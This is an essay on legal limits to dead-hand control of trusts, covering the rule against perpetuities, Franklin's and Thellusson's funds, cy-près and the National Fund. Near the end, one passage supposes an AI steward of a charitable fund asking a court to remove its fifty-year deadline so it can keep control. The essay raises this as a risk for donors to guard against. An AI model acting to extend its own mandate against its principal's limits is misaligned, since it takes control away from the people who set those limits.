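Butler (2000), in *Long Live the Dead Hand*, compares a family that accumulates land with a monopolist, because people who need the land have to accept the family's terms just as customers have to pay the monopolist's price. Large fortunes often shrink when heirs divide, spend or mismanage them, but a perpetual trust can protect the capital from this. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, sees a revival of the fee tail, an old form of ownership that kept land in one line of descent. He warns that perpetual trusts promote inherited wealth within families and can avoid tax indefinitely.

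Butler nevertheless wants to repeal the rule because he thinks it does little to prevent the concentration of wealth. The common-law rule does not limit how much anyone can leave. A billionaire could leave everything outright to an only child, but a court would strike down a gift of £5,000 to grandchildren who reach 25.

Hirsch and Wang add that most people leave most of their property to their spouses and children even when nobody makes them. Ending a family trust early would therefore move little of the money to other families. A trust for all the descendants might even make the family more equal, since its trustee can help a poor cousin whom a rich uncle would have left out of his will. A trust for the eldest child in each generation would make the family less equal, and they accept that there is a case for limiting such trusts.

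Hirsch and Wang rely on taxation to spread wealth beyond the family, which is a good answer only if the tax works. If Cronan is right that perpetual trusts can escape it, removing the time limit also removes one of the few things that would eventually expose the fortune to tax.

### The dead have no standing

The most radical objection, summed up in Thomas Jefferson's remark that the earth belongs to the living, is that the dead have no claim to obedience because rights protect only people who can gain or lose by them. The English philosopher William Godwin wrote in 1793 that it was an extravagant fiction to let an owner dispose of events "when he is himself no longer in the world". Hobhouse wanted property always to have a living owner who could manage it according to current needs. The dead are also less accountable, because they escape the anger that a living man faces when he treats his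 relatives badly.

Taken literally, this argument would invalidate even the will of someone who has just died, and Godwin himself thought that an attempt to abolish wills would do more harm than good. Adam Smith, in lectures that survive in students' notes from the 1760s, said that we carry out a friend's last wishes from "a kind of piety for the dead", and would be distressed to think that others might ignore ours. But he thought this feeling wears off within a few years, and that nobody has it for a stranger who died a century ago. Smith could therefore accept wills and still regard "an extension of this power to the end of the world" as a different matter.

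The best argument for honoring the wishes of the dead is that a court that carries out an old will reassures people who are making plans now. A landowner who gives up the right to build on a wetland, for example, gains little if her grandson can build there as soon as she dies. Harding (2009), in *Perpetual Property*, finds that time limits are disappearing in several parts of property law, including intellectual property and conservation agreements over land. The immediate causes vary, from tax rules to lobbying by the entertainment industry, but she suggests that a shared desire for permanence may help to explain the trend.

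Hirsch and Wang find this argument less convincing. They argue that people can want their own wills obeyed without wanting strangers' wills obeyed, and they think few people today strongly wish to control property after their grandchildren's time. The disagreement is partly about how much certainty planners need. The landowner may be content if later generations can build on the wetland only for a very good reason, and the law can offer her that without promising that the ban will last forever.

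### Is the rule the right tool?

Tradition also supports letting people decide what happens to their property after death. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes an article whose introduction describes freedom of disposition as the organizing principle of American succession law, though never an absolute freedom. *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control* (Waggoner, 2010) reports that in 2010 the American Law Institute called the spread of perpetual trusts ill advised. The Institute also proposed a new rule that would largely confine conditional gifts to two generations after the donor's.

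Shepard (2012), in *Which the Deader Hand*, thinks this was a mistake. Judges designed the rule against perpetuities for a society where families tied up land, and he argues lawyers have since solved that problem by other means. Some of the old dangers remain in a new form, but he compares the rule to a medieval barber's amputation saw, used where a surgeon needs a scalpel. Butler likewise prefers that courts strike down a restriction only when it does social or economic harm.

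The criticism of the rule is convincing, since it destroys harmless gifts and misses harmful conditions. Whether a legislature can safely abolish it depends on what other tools the law provides. English beneficiaries can use *Saunders v Vautier* to end a trust early. Most American states rejected this approach after *Claflin v. Claflin* (Massachusetts, 1889), and Hirsch and Wang found in 1992 that they still required strict compliance with a private settlor's terms. Where beneficiaries cannot end a trust and courts cannot change it, a crude time limit may be the beneficiaries' only protection.

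### What each reason condemns

The arguments about turns and standing are objections to long duration. They apply even to a small, flexible and well-managed trust if it lasts 300 years, because the living still cannot redirect the money to someone else. An end date or a power for the living to end the trust would answer them.

The arguments about ignorance and better uses are objections to rigid terms. Rigid terms become more harmful over time, but a bad one can do harm within a few years, as when the widow's brother had to keep shares in a failing brewery. The remedy is to let a trustee or court depart from the instructions. Shortening the trust without changing the instructions would only reduce the damage.

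The argument about concentration is about how much power someone holds. A fund that owns most of the houses in a town has too much power over the tenants from its first day, even if its terms are flexible and it will end in twenty years. Taxing the fund or breaking it up would reduce that power, but ending it might pass all the houses to a single heir.

The rule against perpetuities deals with duration only indirectly and barely addresses the other two problems. Repealing the rule can also leave some of the problems unsolved. If a legislature drops it because trustees can now sell land, that answers the objection that trusts keep land from better uses, but later generations still don't get their turn to decide how the property is used. Similarly, an AI steward's mandate could expire after thirty years and still give it far too much power until then.

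## Franklin, Thellusson and money left to grow for centuries

A settlor can gain the most power after death by stopping anyone from spending the money. Accumulation means adding a trust's income to its capital instead of paying it out. In theory, a fund that accumulates for a century or two can become enormous. Peter Thellusson, Jonathan Holdeen and Benjamin Franklin all tried accumulation, but each fund grew to far less than the theoretical amount.

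### Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, an English merchant, died in 1797, leaving more than £600,000 and land that brought in about £5,000 a year. He ordered his trustees to save the income until all of his children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren alive at his death had died, and then to divide everything among his living descendants. One estimate put the eventual fund at over £14 million, which was plausible in theory. The last of these people died 59 years after him, and by then, at 5 per cent a year, the £600,000 and the reinvested rents would have grown to about £12 million.

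Thellusson's family challenged the will and lost, first in 1799 and then in the House of Lords in 1805. The trust complied with the rule against perpetuities because he had limited its length to the lifetimes of people alive when he died, and no other law then limited how long a trustee could save.

Parliament passed the Accumulations Act in 1800, before the House of Lords ruled on Thellusson's will. The Act let settlors have income accumulated for only one of four periods: the settlor's own life, 21 years after the settlor's death, the childhood of anyone alive or already conceived at that death, or the childhood of anyone who would have been entitled to the income as an adult. Under the Act, the widow in the brewery family could have told her brother to save the dividends for 21 years, but not for the whole of her son's life. If a will ordered a longer accumulation, courts generally cut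 it down to the permitted period.

The Act came too late to affect Thellusson's will. The last measuring life ended in 1856, and Thellusson's descendants then fought over which of them were the heirs until the House of Lords decided in 1859. By then legal costs had consumed so much that the winners received not much more than Thellusson had left. The case is probably the model for Jarndyce and Jarndyce, the long-running lawsuit in Charles Dickens's *Bleak House*.

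England limited accumulation for two centuries. In 2009, on the Law Commission's advice, Parliament removed the limit for new private trusts, which can now save their income for the whole 125-year perpetuity period. A will like Thellusson's would be valid again. At 5 per cent a year, £1 million would grow to about £445 million over that period, before tax and costs.

Charities must still normally stop accumulating income after 21 years, although the settlor can choose his or her own lifetime instead, and a court or the Charity Commission can allow longer. The stricter treatment makes sense because a charity can last forever, and one that only saved would never help anybody.

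### Holdeen's thousand-year trusts

American courts have usually asked whether a charity's accumulation is reasonable, without setting a limit in years. Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, tested this approach in the middle of the twentieth century by setting up charitable trusts meant to run for 500 to 1,000 years. The trustees would pay a small part of the income to a Unitarian church body and save the rest. The money would eventually go to the state of Pennsylvania, which Holdeen hoped could then govern without taxes.

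At 4 per cent a year, $1 million would reach about $330 trillion after 500 years, roughly three times what the whole world now produces in a year. No fund could keep growing like that, because it would run out of investments that still earned 4 per cent. But its trustees would have alarming economic power long before that happened.

In 1979 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania agreed with a lower court that Holdeen's accumulation was unreasonable and void. The judges kept the trusts but ended the accumulation, so the income now goes to the Unitarian Universalist Association, the successor of the church body Holdeen had named. The association has spent much of it on social programmes in India. Pennsylvania's courts had earlier let Franklin's 200-year trust continue, but that money was supposed to help people throughout the 200 years, while most of Holdeen's would have helped nobody until the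 end.

### Franklin's plan

The idea for Franklin's trust seems to have come from a joke. The newspaper columnist DeLeon (1993) recounts that a French mathematician, Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour, made fun of American optimism in 1785 by parodying Franklin's *Poor Richard*. His character, Fortunate Richard, left a small sum that nobody could use until it had earned interest for 500 years. Franklin, who was 79, wrote to thank him for a great idea.

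Franklin had promised £2,000 of his salary as President of Pennsylvania to make the River Schuylkill navigable, but he came to think so small a sum would achieve little. His *Codicil to his Will*, an addition he signed in June 1789, instead divided the money equally between Boston, where he was born, and Philadelphia, where he had made his career. Two friends had lent him the money to set up as a printer, and he wanted to do the same for other young men.

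Under the codicil, a married tradesman under 25 who had served an apprenticeship in the town could borrow between £15 and £60 at 5 per cent. Two respectable citizens had to vouch for his character and promise to repay the loan if he did not. He would repay a tenth of the principal each year, with interest, and the managers would lend the money out again. In Boston the managers were the selectmen, who ran the town, and the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches. In Philadelphia the city corporation managed the loans. Franklin expected the managers in both cities to work without pay.

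Franklin calculated that each fund would contain £131,000 after 100 years. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for a second century. By the end of that century, each fund would hold £4,061,000, of which the city would receive £1,061,000 and the state £3 million, to spend as they chose. Franklin added that he was "not presuming to carry my views farther".

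His arithmetic is right, apart from some rounding:

£1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ = £131,501

£31,000 × 131 = £4,061,000

Franklin dropped the odd £501 and rounded the multiplier down from 131.5 to 131. Without the rounding, the final figure would have been about £4,142,000, or 2 per cent higher.

The assumptions behind the arithmetic were much less realistic. Every pound always had to be out on loan, nobody could default, and the managers could have no expenses. There also had to be enough young tradesmen to borrow the money. With a limit of £60 a loan, £1,000 needs at least 17 borrowers, £131,000 needs about 2,200, and £4,061,000 needs about 68,000 in each city. Because borrowers would repay a tenth each year, the actual numbers would have been higher. Franklin saw part of the problem and suggested that Boston could lend any surplus to neighbouring towns. He also admitted that he had perhaps flattered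 himself "with a vain fancy" in expecting the plan to run uninterrupted for so long.

### The borrowers disappear

Boston received $4,444.44 from Franklin's executors in March 1791 and made its first loans that May. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960) recounts what followed. For a few years nearly all the money was out on loan. Then the number of qualified applicants fell steadily until 1811. By 1836 the managers were lending less than 6 per cent of the fund, by 1866 less than 1 per cent, and after 1886 nothing. Applicants had trouble finding people to guarantee their loans, economic conditions had changed, and fewer young men were serving formal apprenticeships.

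*Ben Franklin Trusts* (2017), a blog post that draws on the Boston fund's internal statistics, reports that towards the end of the first century almost nine in ten borrowers left their guarantors to repay the loans. These defaults probably cost the fund very little, since the guarantors did pay and the managers were lending only a small part of its money, but they may explain why guarantors were hard to find.

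From about 1819 the Boston managers invested the money they could not lend, and from 1827 most of it was with a single firm, the Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company. This was the biggest change anyone made to Franklin's plan, and the managers made it themselves. The codicil did not provide for any investment except loans. The court did not say until 1960 that Franklin would not have wanted the fund to stop growing merely because the loans had failed.

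Philadelphia followed Franklin's instructions more closely and had more trouble with bad debts. According to a report to the city's Common Council, reprinted in *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times*, 193 people had borrowed from the fund by the start of 1837, most of them taking $260. Of the 112 people who then had loans, 19 had paid neither principal nor interest. *Ben Franklin Trusts* reports that the fund was worth $53,500 in 1883 and $72,819 five years later. Franklin had forecast the equivalent of about $582,000 by the end of the first century.

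Schwartz (2009), in *Ben Franklin's Gift that Keeps on Giving*, partly blames officials, who he says diverted huge sums to pay public debts in Philadelphia and for favourite building projects in Boston. That may be true of Philadelphia, but it is hard to believe of Boston, where the fund had grown by more than 4.5 per cent a year by the early 1890s.

### Eighty years without lawful managers

Boston abolished its selectmen when it became a city in 1822, and Franklin had not said who should replace them as managers of his fund. The mayor and aldermen took over their role alongside the ministers, and nobody seriously objected for about eighty years.

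The question became important when there was money to spend. In May 1902 eleven aldermen voted to buy land with the fund, while two ministers and two other aldermen voted against it. The mayor asked the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court whether the aldermen had the power to do so. In *City of Boston v. Doyle* (1903), the court held that Franklin's board had ceased to exist in 1822, that the aldermen had never had any authority over the fund, and that people's long acceptance of the arrangement did not make it lawful. The vote was therefore void.

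The court used its general power to supervise charities to appoint nine new managers, including the mayor, to serve with the ministers. It considered why Franklin had chosen the selectmen. In 1789 the nine selectmen had represented much of the ability and integrity of a small town, but the aldermen of 1903 represented little of either in a large city and had lost their executive duties. The court therefore chose citizens for their personal qualities.

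It was even unclear which ministers were entitled to places. The Congregational churches had divided over the doctrine of the Trinity around 1815, and the oldest of them in Boston had become Unitarian. The judges held that Franklin had not been thinking of fine theological distinctions, so that church's minister could keep his place. But they thought King's Chapel had stopped being Episcopalian, so the Episcopalian place belonged to the minister of Christ Church.

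In 1908 the legislature turned the managers into a corporation, the Franklin Foundation. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the change in *City of Boston v. Curley* (1931) because the managers' duties stayed the same. But the court required the managers to choose investments themselves rather than leave this to a finance committee, since trustees have a personal duty to exercise judgement.

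### The heirs and the first payout

Some of Franklin's descendants tried to claim the money as the first century ended. According to Schwartz, Albert Bache, a navy paymaster, petitioned a Philadelphia court for them in September 1890, and the heirs filed a similar petition in Boston nine days later. They argued that the common law did not allow a trust like Franklin's. The appeal in *Franklin's Estate*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in 1892, rested on the claim that the bequest was void. The heirs lost in both cities. One Philadelphia judge said that being a perpetuity was no objection to a charity, and that a donor could set one up forever or for a term of years.

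The Boston payout was due on 1 July 1891, but according to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, a suit by Franklin's heirs prevented the managers from dividing the fund on time. When they did divide it, the fund was too small for Franklin's plan to spend £100,000 and keep £31,000, so they kept his proportions and paid out 100/131 of it.

The published figures for the payout differ, but interest accounts for the differences. The court's 1960 judgment gives the basic share as $298,602.04, which with interest came to $329,300.38 when the managers paid it to the city treasurer in January 1894. Its judgments of 1931 and 1993 give $322,490.20, which is exactly the basic share plus 8 per cent, or two years' simple interest at 4 per cent. The basic share implies that the whole fund was worth about $391,000 in July 1891, two-thirds of what Franklin had predicted.

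The money then sat with the treasurer while the city and the managers argued over who could spend it. By January 1907 it had grown to $438,742, a return of just over 2 per cent a year. It paid for a technical school, the Franklin Union, which opened in September 1908, 17 years after the payout was due. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie endowed the school with about $408,000. A school for industrial workers fitted Franklin's original aim fairly well and counted as one of the public works he had asked for. In Philadelphia, according to Schwartz, most of the public share went to the Franklin Institute, a centre for science and technical education.

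### Attempts to end the Boston trust early

By the 1950s the Franklin Foundation had a loan fund of about $1.5 million that nobody qualified to borrow from, and a school that needed money. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature passed a law to end the trust and give the money to the school. A state commission had argued that the country needed technicians for its scientific race with the Soviet Union. The law required court approval, which the court refused in 1960.

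The Foundation argued that the trust's only purpose, lending to young craftsmen, had become impossible. The judges found a second purpose, to make substantial gifts to the people of 1891 and 1991. It didn't matter that the loans had ended or that the fund would never reach Franklin's total. They also held that only a court could decide whether a trust had achieved its purposes, so the legislature's opinion did not bind them. They suspected that the Foundation preferred a statute because the school would have had to compete with other charities under cy-près, a court's power to redirect a failed charitable gift to a similar purpose.

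This reasoning favoured the people of 1991 over the people of 1960, although neither group had any part in writing the codicil. Fairness between generations does not clearly support that result, because the money was no more useful to the later generation than to the earlier one, and Franklin had picked the date without knowing anything about either.

In 1977 the legislature considered another bill, which would have committed the money to Boston University when the trust ended. The judges advised that this would be unconstitutional because the legislature would be exercising the court's cy-près power. They read the codicil as leaving the choice of purposes to the governments of 1991, so legislators in 1977 could not make that choice, even if they let the trust run its full term.

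The managers did start lending again. Nealon (1993) reported in the *Boston Globe* that the fund had recently been making loans to medical students, who were not the apprentices Franklin had in mind. She did not say who had authorised the change. The judges may have encouraged the managers in 1960 by remarking that they could probably find some charitable use for the income. By the end, about $3.5 million of the fund's $4.6 million was in outstanding loans.

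Philadelphia's managers also found new borrowers. DeLeon says most of their loans in the last fifty years were home mortgages. Schwartz counts 1,749 loans, worth $3,476,000 in total, to young people for study or technical training between 1962 and 1976, but does not give separate figures for the two cities.

### What the balances in 1990 count

Franklin died in April 1790, and on the 200th anniversary newspapers reported figures for the money he left that seem to contradict each other. *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) gave about $4.5 million for Boston and $520,000 for Philadelphia, while other accounts put Philadelphia at about $2 million.

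Boston's $4.5 million is for the whole fund, but the $520,000 is only the city of Philadelphia's share. *How a 200-Year-Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin Made Boston and Philadelphia a Fortune* (Mental Floss) gives the state's share as about $1.5 million. The codicil confirms this explanation, since Franklin gave the city £1,061,000 out of £4,061,000, or about 26 per cent. If 26 per cent is $520,000, the whole Philadelphia fund is just under $2 million. Adding Boston's $4.5 million gives the combined $6.5 million in *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990).

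Woltman's report also said Massachusetts would receive about 20 per cent of the Boston fund. This is probably a mix-up, because Franklin gave the state nearly three-quarters and the city the rest.

Later sources give more exact figures. DeLeon reported $2,256,952.05 for Philadelphia in early 1993. For Boston, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993) gives $4,646,613.48 without a precise date. *Bicentennial* (2014), a book chapter on the two funds, gives the same amount to the dollar from the accounts for the 1989 financial year, so the judges were apparently using a balance from before the trust ended.

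Sources also disagree about how far the funds fell short of Franklin's target. Yenawine (1995), in the doctoral dissertation *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, compares the $6.5 million with a forecast of $36 million, which is the value of two funds of £4,061,000 at the 1791 rate of about $4.44 to the pound. *Ben's Life and Will* puts the forecast at about $7 million for one city, which seems to rely on a modern exchange rate of less than two dollars to the pound. Yenawine's comparison is better because the executors paid Boston in dollars in 1791 and the fund grew in dollars afterwards. On that basis, the forecast for each city was about $18 million, and Boston had a quarter of that.

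### What the money earned

Comparing the first and last balances makes the Boston trust look worse than it was. Growth from $4,444 in 1791 to $4,646,613 in 1989 is about 3.6 per cent a year, but this ignores the money that left the fund after the first century. Counting the payout, the yearly return *r* has to satisfy

4,444 = 329,300 ÷ (1 + *r*)¹⁰²·⁸ + 4,646,613 ÷ (1 + *r*)¹⁹⁸·³

where the exponents are the years from March 1791 to each date. The answer is about 4.5 per cent. If the final balance belongs to 1991 instead of 1989, the answer hardly changes.

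| Date | Boston fund | Growth per year since the last balance |
|---|---|---|
| March 1791 | $4,444 | |
| July 1891 | about $391,000 | 4.6% |
| January 1894, after the payout | about $102,000 | |
| January 1930 | $476,349 | 4.4% |
| February 1959 | $1,578,098 | 4.2% |
| 1989 | $4,646,613 | 3.6% |

Franklin overestimated the annual return by only about half a percentage point, but over 200 years that was enough to leave less than half of the money he expected. Legal fights and idle balances explain part of the shortfall, but even a well-run fund of safe loans and bonds would have had trouble earning 5 per cent a year after costs for that long.

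The last row of the table is the most damaging. Between 1959 and 1989 the fund nearly tripled, but American consumer prices rose more than fourfold, so it could buy about 30 per cent less at the end than when the Foundation asked the court to release it. By refusing, the judges left the people of 1991 a gift worth less than the people of 1960 would have received. Medical students did have the use of some of the money in the meantime, and the judges could not have predicted the inflation of the 1970s.

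Philadelphia's return is less certain because Schwartz gives no amount for its payout. He puts the fund at roughly $100,000 in 1890, which seems high given that it stood at $72,819 two years earlier. If the city paid out the same proportion as Boston, its return over the whole period was about 3.5 per cent a year, and nearly all of its shortfall against Boston would come from the first century. In the second, the remaining $24,000 would have grown at about 4.6 per cent a year, faster than Boston's 4 per cent, even though Philadelphia was still lending to individuals. This rough estimate casts doubt on the common view that Boston was simply the better investor.

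### What the end date did

The Boston trust expired on 30 June 1991. The school went to court again, claiming that the 1958 law now entitled it to the money. The judges ruled against it in 1993, because the law was a plan to end the trust early and had lost all effect when the court rejected it in 1960. The city and the state would receive the fund, as Franklin had written. An assistant attorney general told Nealon that the ruling would show donors that courts would carry out their wishes.

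The end date made the trust much easier to stop. In 1960, the people who wanted to stop it had to prove that it had failed, and they could not, even though nobody had taken out one of Franklin's loans for more than seventy years. In 1991, when the term ended, nobody had to prove anything, and the judges said the money could be paid out without a court's permission. A fixed expiry would give an AI's mandate the same advantage, since people would not have to prove that its instructions had gone wrong to end it.

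The 1991 end date did much less for the people who lived before it. The last apprentice took out his loan in about 1886. For the next 105 years the main instruction no longer worked, and the living could make only minor changes to it. The date even made the trust harder to end, since the judges treated it as a promise to a particular generation. If Franklin had set no date and simply asked the managers to make loans, the Foundation's argument in 1960 would have been much stronger.

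Once the money was free to spend, Philadelphia kept much of Franklin's plan. The mayor had suggested spending it on a party with the entertainers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin, but an advisory committee proposed grants for students learning a trade. In January 1993 a judge decreed that most of the money should help recent high school graduates train in trades, crafts and applied sciences. Local foundations would invest it, and a committee would meet about every decade to check that the fund still met Franklin's intentions. The judge told DeLeon he thought it would be wonderful if the fund could last more than 200 years. The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story* records a separate gift of $850,000, which the museum used for a new building project.

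The Boston school had been counting on the money since 1958, and its president told Nealon that it lived "hand to mouth every day". Schwartz reports that it eventually received the fund. If so, the living were able to do in the 1990s what the court had prevented in 1960, and they didn't need a theory about Franklin's purposes to justify it, because the money was by then theirs.

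## Charitable trusts: permanent, but open to change

A family trust may not leave its ownership undecided beyond the perpetuity period, but a charity such as Franklin's fund can last for ever. Courts can tolerate this partly because they can change a charity's purposes when those purposes stop working.

### Why a charity can last for ever

The rule against perpetuities can apply to gifts to charity, although several judges have declared that it does not. *Charities and the rule against perpetuities*, an article on Canadian law, explains that a gift that will reach a charity only if some uncertain event happens must still vest in time. If the widow had left the brewery shares to her family until the brewery closed, and then to the town hospital, the hospital would get nothing from a closure 200 years later.

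Charitable trusts can last indefinitely, unlike private purpose trusts. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could agree to end it, so it might tie up money for ever. At common law, courts therefore limit private purpose trusts, such as a trust to look after a grave, to the perpetuity period, usually 21 years.

In return, the settlor loses some freedom to choose the trust's purpose. In English law, every purpose of a charity must belong to a recognised class, such as relieving poverty or advancing education, and must benefit the public. A trust to educate the widow's descendants would not qualify. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities, can investigate the trustees, and the Attorney General, the government's chief lawyer, can take them to court on the public's behalf.

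Lawyers usually defend the special treatment by pointing to this public benefit. The Canadian article casts doubt on this defence, because every gift to charity benefits the public and the law still strikes down some of them for vesting too late. It finds a better explanation for one exception in *Christ's Hospital v Grainger*, an English case of 1849. A testator left money to the corporation of Reading for charitable uses. If Reading neglected the trust for a year, the money was to go to the corporation of London for a school, Christ's Hospital. Reading neglected the trust about 200 years after his death, and the court still let the school have the money. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, reasoned that the money was no more tied up in London than it had been in Reading. Striking out the gift to the school would not have freed the money, because Reading would have held it for ever.

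This exception would help the donor in the earlier example, whose failed exit clause gave the fund to whichever generation ended the AI's stewardship. If the stewardship were a charity, she could name a second charity, run by people, to take the fund if the AI ever neglected its terms. That clause would never be too remote to be valid. The English Act of 2009 preserves the exception.

### Cy-près

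The name cy-près comes from Norman French, and Cottenham defined it in 1844 as "as near as possible" to the object that has failed. In England the court or the Charity Commission can apply it. Trustees have a duty to ask for it when their charity can no longer put its money to good use, and the Attorney General can also ask.

Courts could traditionally change a charitable trust's purpose only if it had become impossible or impracticable. Parliament widened this test in 1960, and the current version is in the Charities Act 2011. A court can now act if the original purpose has been fulfilled as far as possible, uses only part of the money, is already adequately provided for by others, or has become harmful to the community and so is no longer charitable. It can also act if the purpose is, for some other reason, no longer a sensible and useful way to spend the money. In judging this last ground,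 the court must consider the spirit of the gift and present social and economic conditions.

When a court finds that a purpose has failed, it chooses a new one. It must consider the spirit of the gift, the desirability of staying close to the original purpose, and the need for a purpose that is suitable and effective today. The American Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most states have adopted, allows cy-près when a purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful.

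The outcome also depends on when the purpose failed. If it could not be carried out from the start, the money may go back to the donor's heirs unless the donor had a general wish to give to charity. If it failed later, the money normally stays in charity.

### The National Fund

In January 1928 Gaspard Farrer, a banker at Barings, anonymously gave about £500,000 to help pay off the British national debt. Zacaroli (2022) quotes letters explaining the plan in *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd*, the judgment that settled the fund's future. The trustees were to save the money until the fund, alone or with others like it, could clear the debt. A friend of Farrer's told the Chancellor, Winston Churchill, that people would give more if they could watch a fund grow than if they only read that some debt had been cancelled. Farrer made the gift conditional on a change in the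 law, and in 1927 Parliament exempted such funds from the limits on remote vesting and accumulation.

Others did contribute, including a branch of the British Legion that sent £2 19s, but nobody has since 1985. By October 2021 the fund held about £600 million, more than a thousand times Farrer's gift. Counting later gifts as growth, the fund had grown by nearly 8 per cent a year, much faster than either of Franklin's funds. But the debt had grown from £7.3 billion to £2,278 billion, about 3,800 times the size of the fund. In more than ninety years, the trustees had never spent any of the money on the charity's purpose.

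The Attorney General asked the High Court in 2018 to redirect the fund. Some descendants of the donors joined the case, because they might inherit the money if the plan had been hopeless from the beginning. Ellison, in *The Curious Case of the National Fund*, describes how he tackled this question as an economist whom the trustee had hired as an expert witness. The fund's size as a share of the debt changes each year as follows:

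new share = (fund × (1 + return on its investments) + new gifts) ÷ (debt × (1 + return paid to lenders) + new borrowing)

New borrowing here excludes interest and is negative when the government runs a surplus. Ellison made 10,000 projections in which each year after 1928 copied a randomly chosen year between 1901 and 1913. The fund eventually cleared the debt in all of them, with a median date of 2045. Those years were mostly peaceful and the government often ran a surplus, which helped the fund. When he added the years of the First World War, the fund still cleared the debt in every projection, but the dates were more spread out. He then repeated the exercise from the present day, using official forecasts of rising deficits, and the fund did not clear the debt by 2100 in any projection.

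In November 2020 Mr Justice Zacaroli held that Farrer's plan had been reasonable in 1928 and had failed later, so the heirs got nothing and the court could use cy-près. The parties then disagreed about the new purpose. The Attorney General wanted to put the money towards the debt immediately, while Zedra, the trustee, wanted a new body that would make grants to charities throughout the United Kingdom.

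Zedra had a strong practical argument against putting the money towards the debt. Paying off £600 million would save about £5.6 million a year in interest, or £1.19 for each primary school pupil. The government expected to borrow £183 billion that year, so it would borrow another £600 million in little more than a day. The judge had some sympathy with this argument, but ruled for the Attorney General in January 2022. He found that Farrer had wanted to help the nation by freeing it from debt, and that reducing the debt was plainly closer to that aim than making grants. The deed had also allowed the trustees to pay off part of the debt in an emergency. The judge said it was not his job to decide on the best use of the money.

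Zedra also claimed that Farrer had wanted to benefit future generations, so the money should be kept for them. The judge did not think this was part of the spirit of the gift. He said that even if it had been, "the future has arrived", a phrase he adopted from Zedra's barrister.

The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in November 2023. WTLR's law report *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd v HM Attorney General* (2024) records that the judges accepted that the money would disappear "except as a book entry", whereas Zedra's plan could have done real good. But they held that a court could not judge whether a purpose was effective without considering the donor's intentions.

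Although the Attorney General's scheme favoured the dead banker's wishes, it gave the living more control than Zedra's would have. Cancelling debt leaves the government of the day slightly freer to spend or cut taxes, while Zedra's new body could have kept the capital and decided indefinitely which causes deserved it.

The Commissioners for the Reduction of the National Debt received £585.1 million in donations in the year to March 2025, according to their *CRND receipts and payments accounts* (2026). Nearly all of it must have come from the fund. The Commissioners put the money into government bonds. Bonds with a face value of £607.4 million were due for cancellation on 9 January 2026, according to the UK Debt Management Office's *Cancellation of Gilt Held in the Donations and Bequests Account* (2026).

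### Changing how a trust is run

Courts can change a trust's administrative terms, which cover how trustees manage it and what they may invest in, more easily than its purposes. In England a trustee or beneficiary of a private trust can ask the court to authorize a transaction that the trustees have no power to make, and the court can agree if the transaction is "expedient". A New York court used a similar power in 1931 to let Joseph Pulitzer's trustees sell their shares in the company that published the *World*. Pulitzer had forbidden the sale, but the court allowed it because the newspaper was losing so much money. The widow's brother could have made the same argument about the brewery. The Uniform Trust Code goes further and lets a court change even the terms about who gets what, if events the settlor did not anticipate make this necessary to further the trust's purposes.

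For charities, the difficulty is telling a trust's administrative terms from its purpose. In 1922 the builder John Laing gave shares in his company to a charitable trust and told the trustees to give everything away within ten years of his death. By the time he died in 1978, the shares had become very valuable. The trustees wanted to keep the capital because the small religious groups they supported needed a steady income more than a large sum. The judge held that the deadline was administrative, so he could not use cy-près, but he removed it under the court's general power over charities. Zacaroli could not use that power for the National Fund because the instruction to wait until the whole debt could be paid was part of Farrer's purpose.

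An AI steward given control of a charitable fund for fifty years might rely on the Laing decision to ask a court to remove the deadline as a mere detail of administration. A donor who wanted to limit a charity by date would need to make clear that the end date was part of its purpose.

### When all the beneficiaries agree

The beneficiaries of a private trust can sometimes end it themselves. *Saunders v Vautier* (1841) concerned £2,000 of East India Company stock that a testator had left to Daniel Vautier, telling the trustees to save the income until Vautier was 25. At 21 he asked for everything, and the court gave it to him. No one else had a reason to object, because only Vautier could ever benefit from the stock.

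The rule extends to any number of adult beneficiaries who all agree, and they don't need a good reason. If some beneficiaries are children or not yet born, the Variation of Trusts Act 1958 lets an English court agree to a change on their behalf, usually only if the change benefits them.

Most American states rejected this rule after *Claflin v. Claflin*. In that case, a father had left his son $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. No one else had a claim to the money, and the son asked for all of it before he was 25. The court refused because the father was free to decide when his son should receive the money, and making him wait broke no rule of law.

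In most states today, beneficiaries who all agree can end a trust early only if no "material purpose" of the settlor remains. Courts have often treated protecting an heir from his own extravagance as such a purpose. Under this rule, Vautier's claim would have depended on whether the testator had some reason for choosing the age of 25.

### New trusts and trust protectors

Many American trustees can change a trust's terms without going to court by moving its assets into a new trust, a practice called decanting. A trustee who has discretion to pay capital to a beneficiary instead pays it to a second trust for that beneficiary, with the terms the trustee wants. Most states have statutes that permit this. The Uniform Trust Decanting Act of 2015 generally requires the trustee to give the beneficiaries 60 days' notice and to act in line with the purposes of the first trust. The trustee cannot use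 decanting to add new beneficiaries. The existing beneficiaries do not have to consent, but they can ask a court to stop the trustee.

The founders of the Formosa Plastics Group set up a Bermuda trust for their children and remoter descendants. In 2005 the trustee used its power to add and exclude beneficiaries to remove the whole family, and moved assets worth about $560 million to a trust for other purposes. The Privy Council in London, which hears final appeals from Bermuda, undid this in *Grand View v Wong* (2022). The judges held that the wording of the power allowed the trustee to do this, but that the trustee had used it for an improper purpose, since the trust existed to benefit the family.

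A trust protector is someone other than the trustee to whom the settlor gives powers over the trust, such as the power to replace the trustee, veto payments or rewrite clauses. The settlor's terms set the standard for using those powers, though several American states now impose a trustee's duties on protectors as well. The widow could have made her family's solicitor protector and let him remove the instruction to keep the brewery shares. She would also have needed to say who should succeed him, or the power might have ended when he died.

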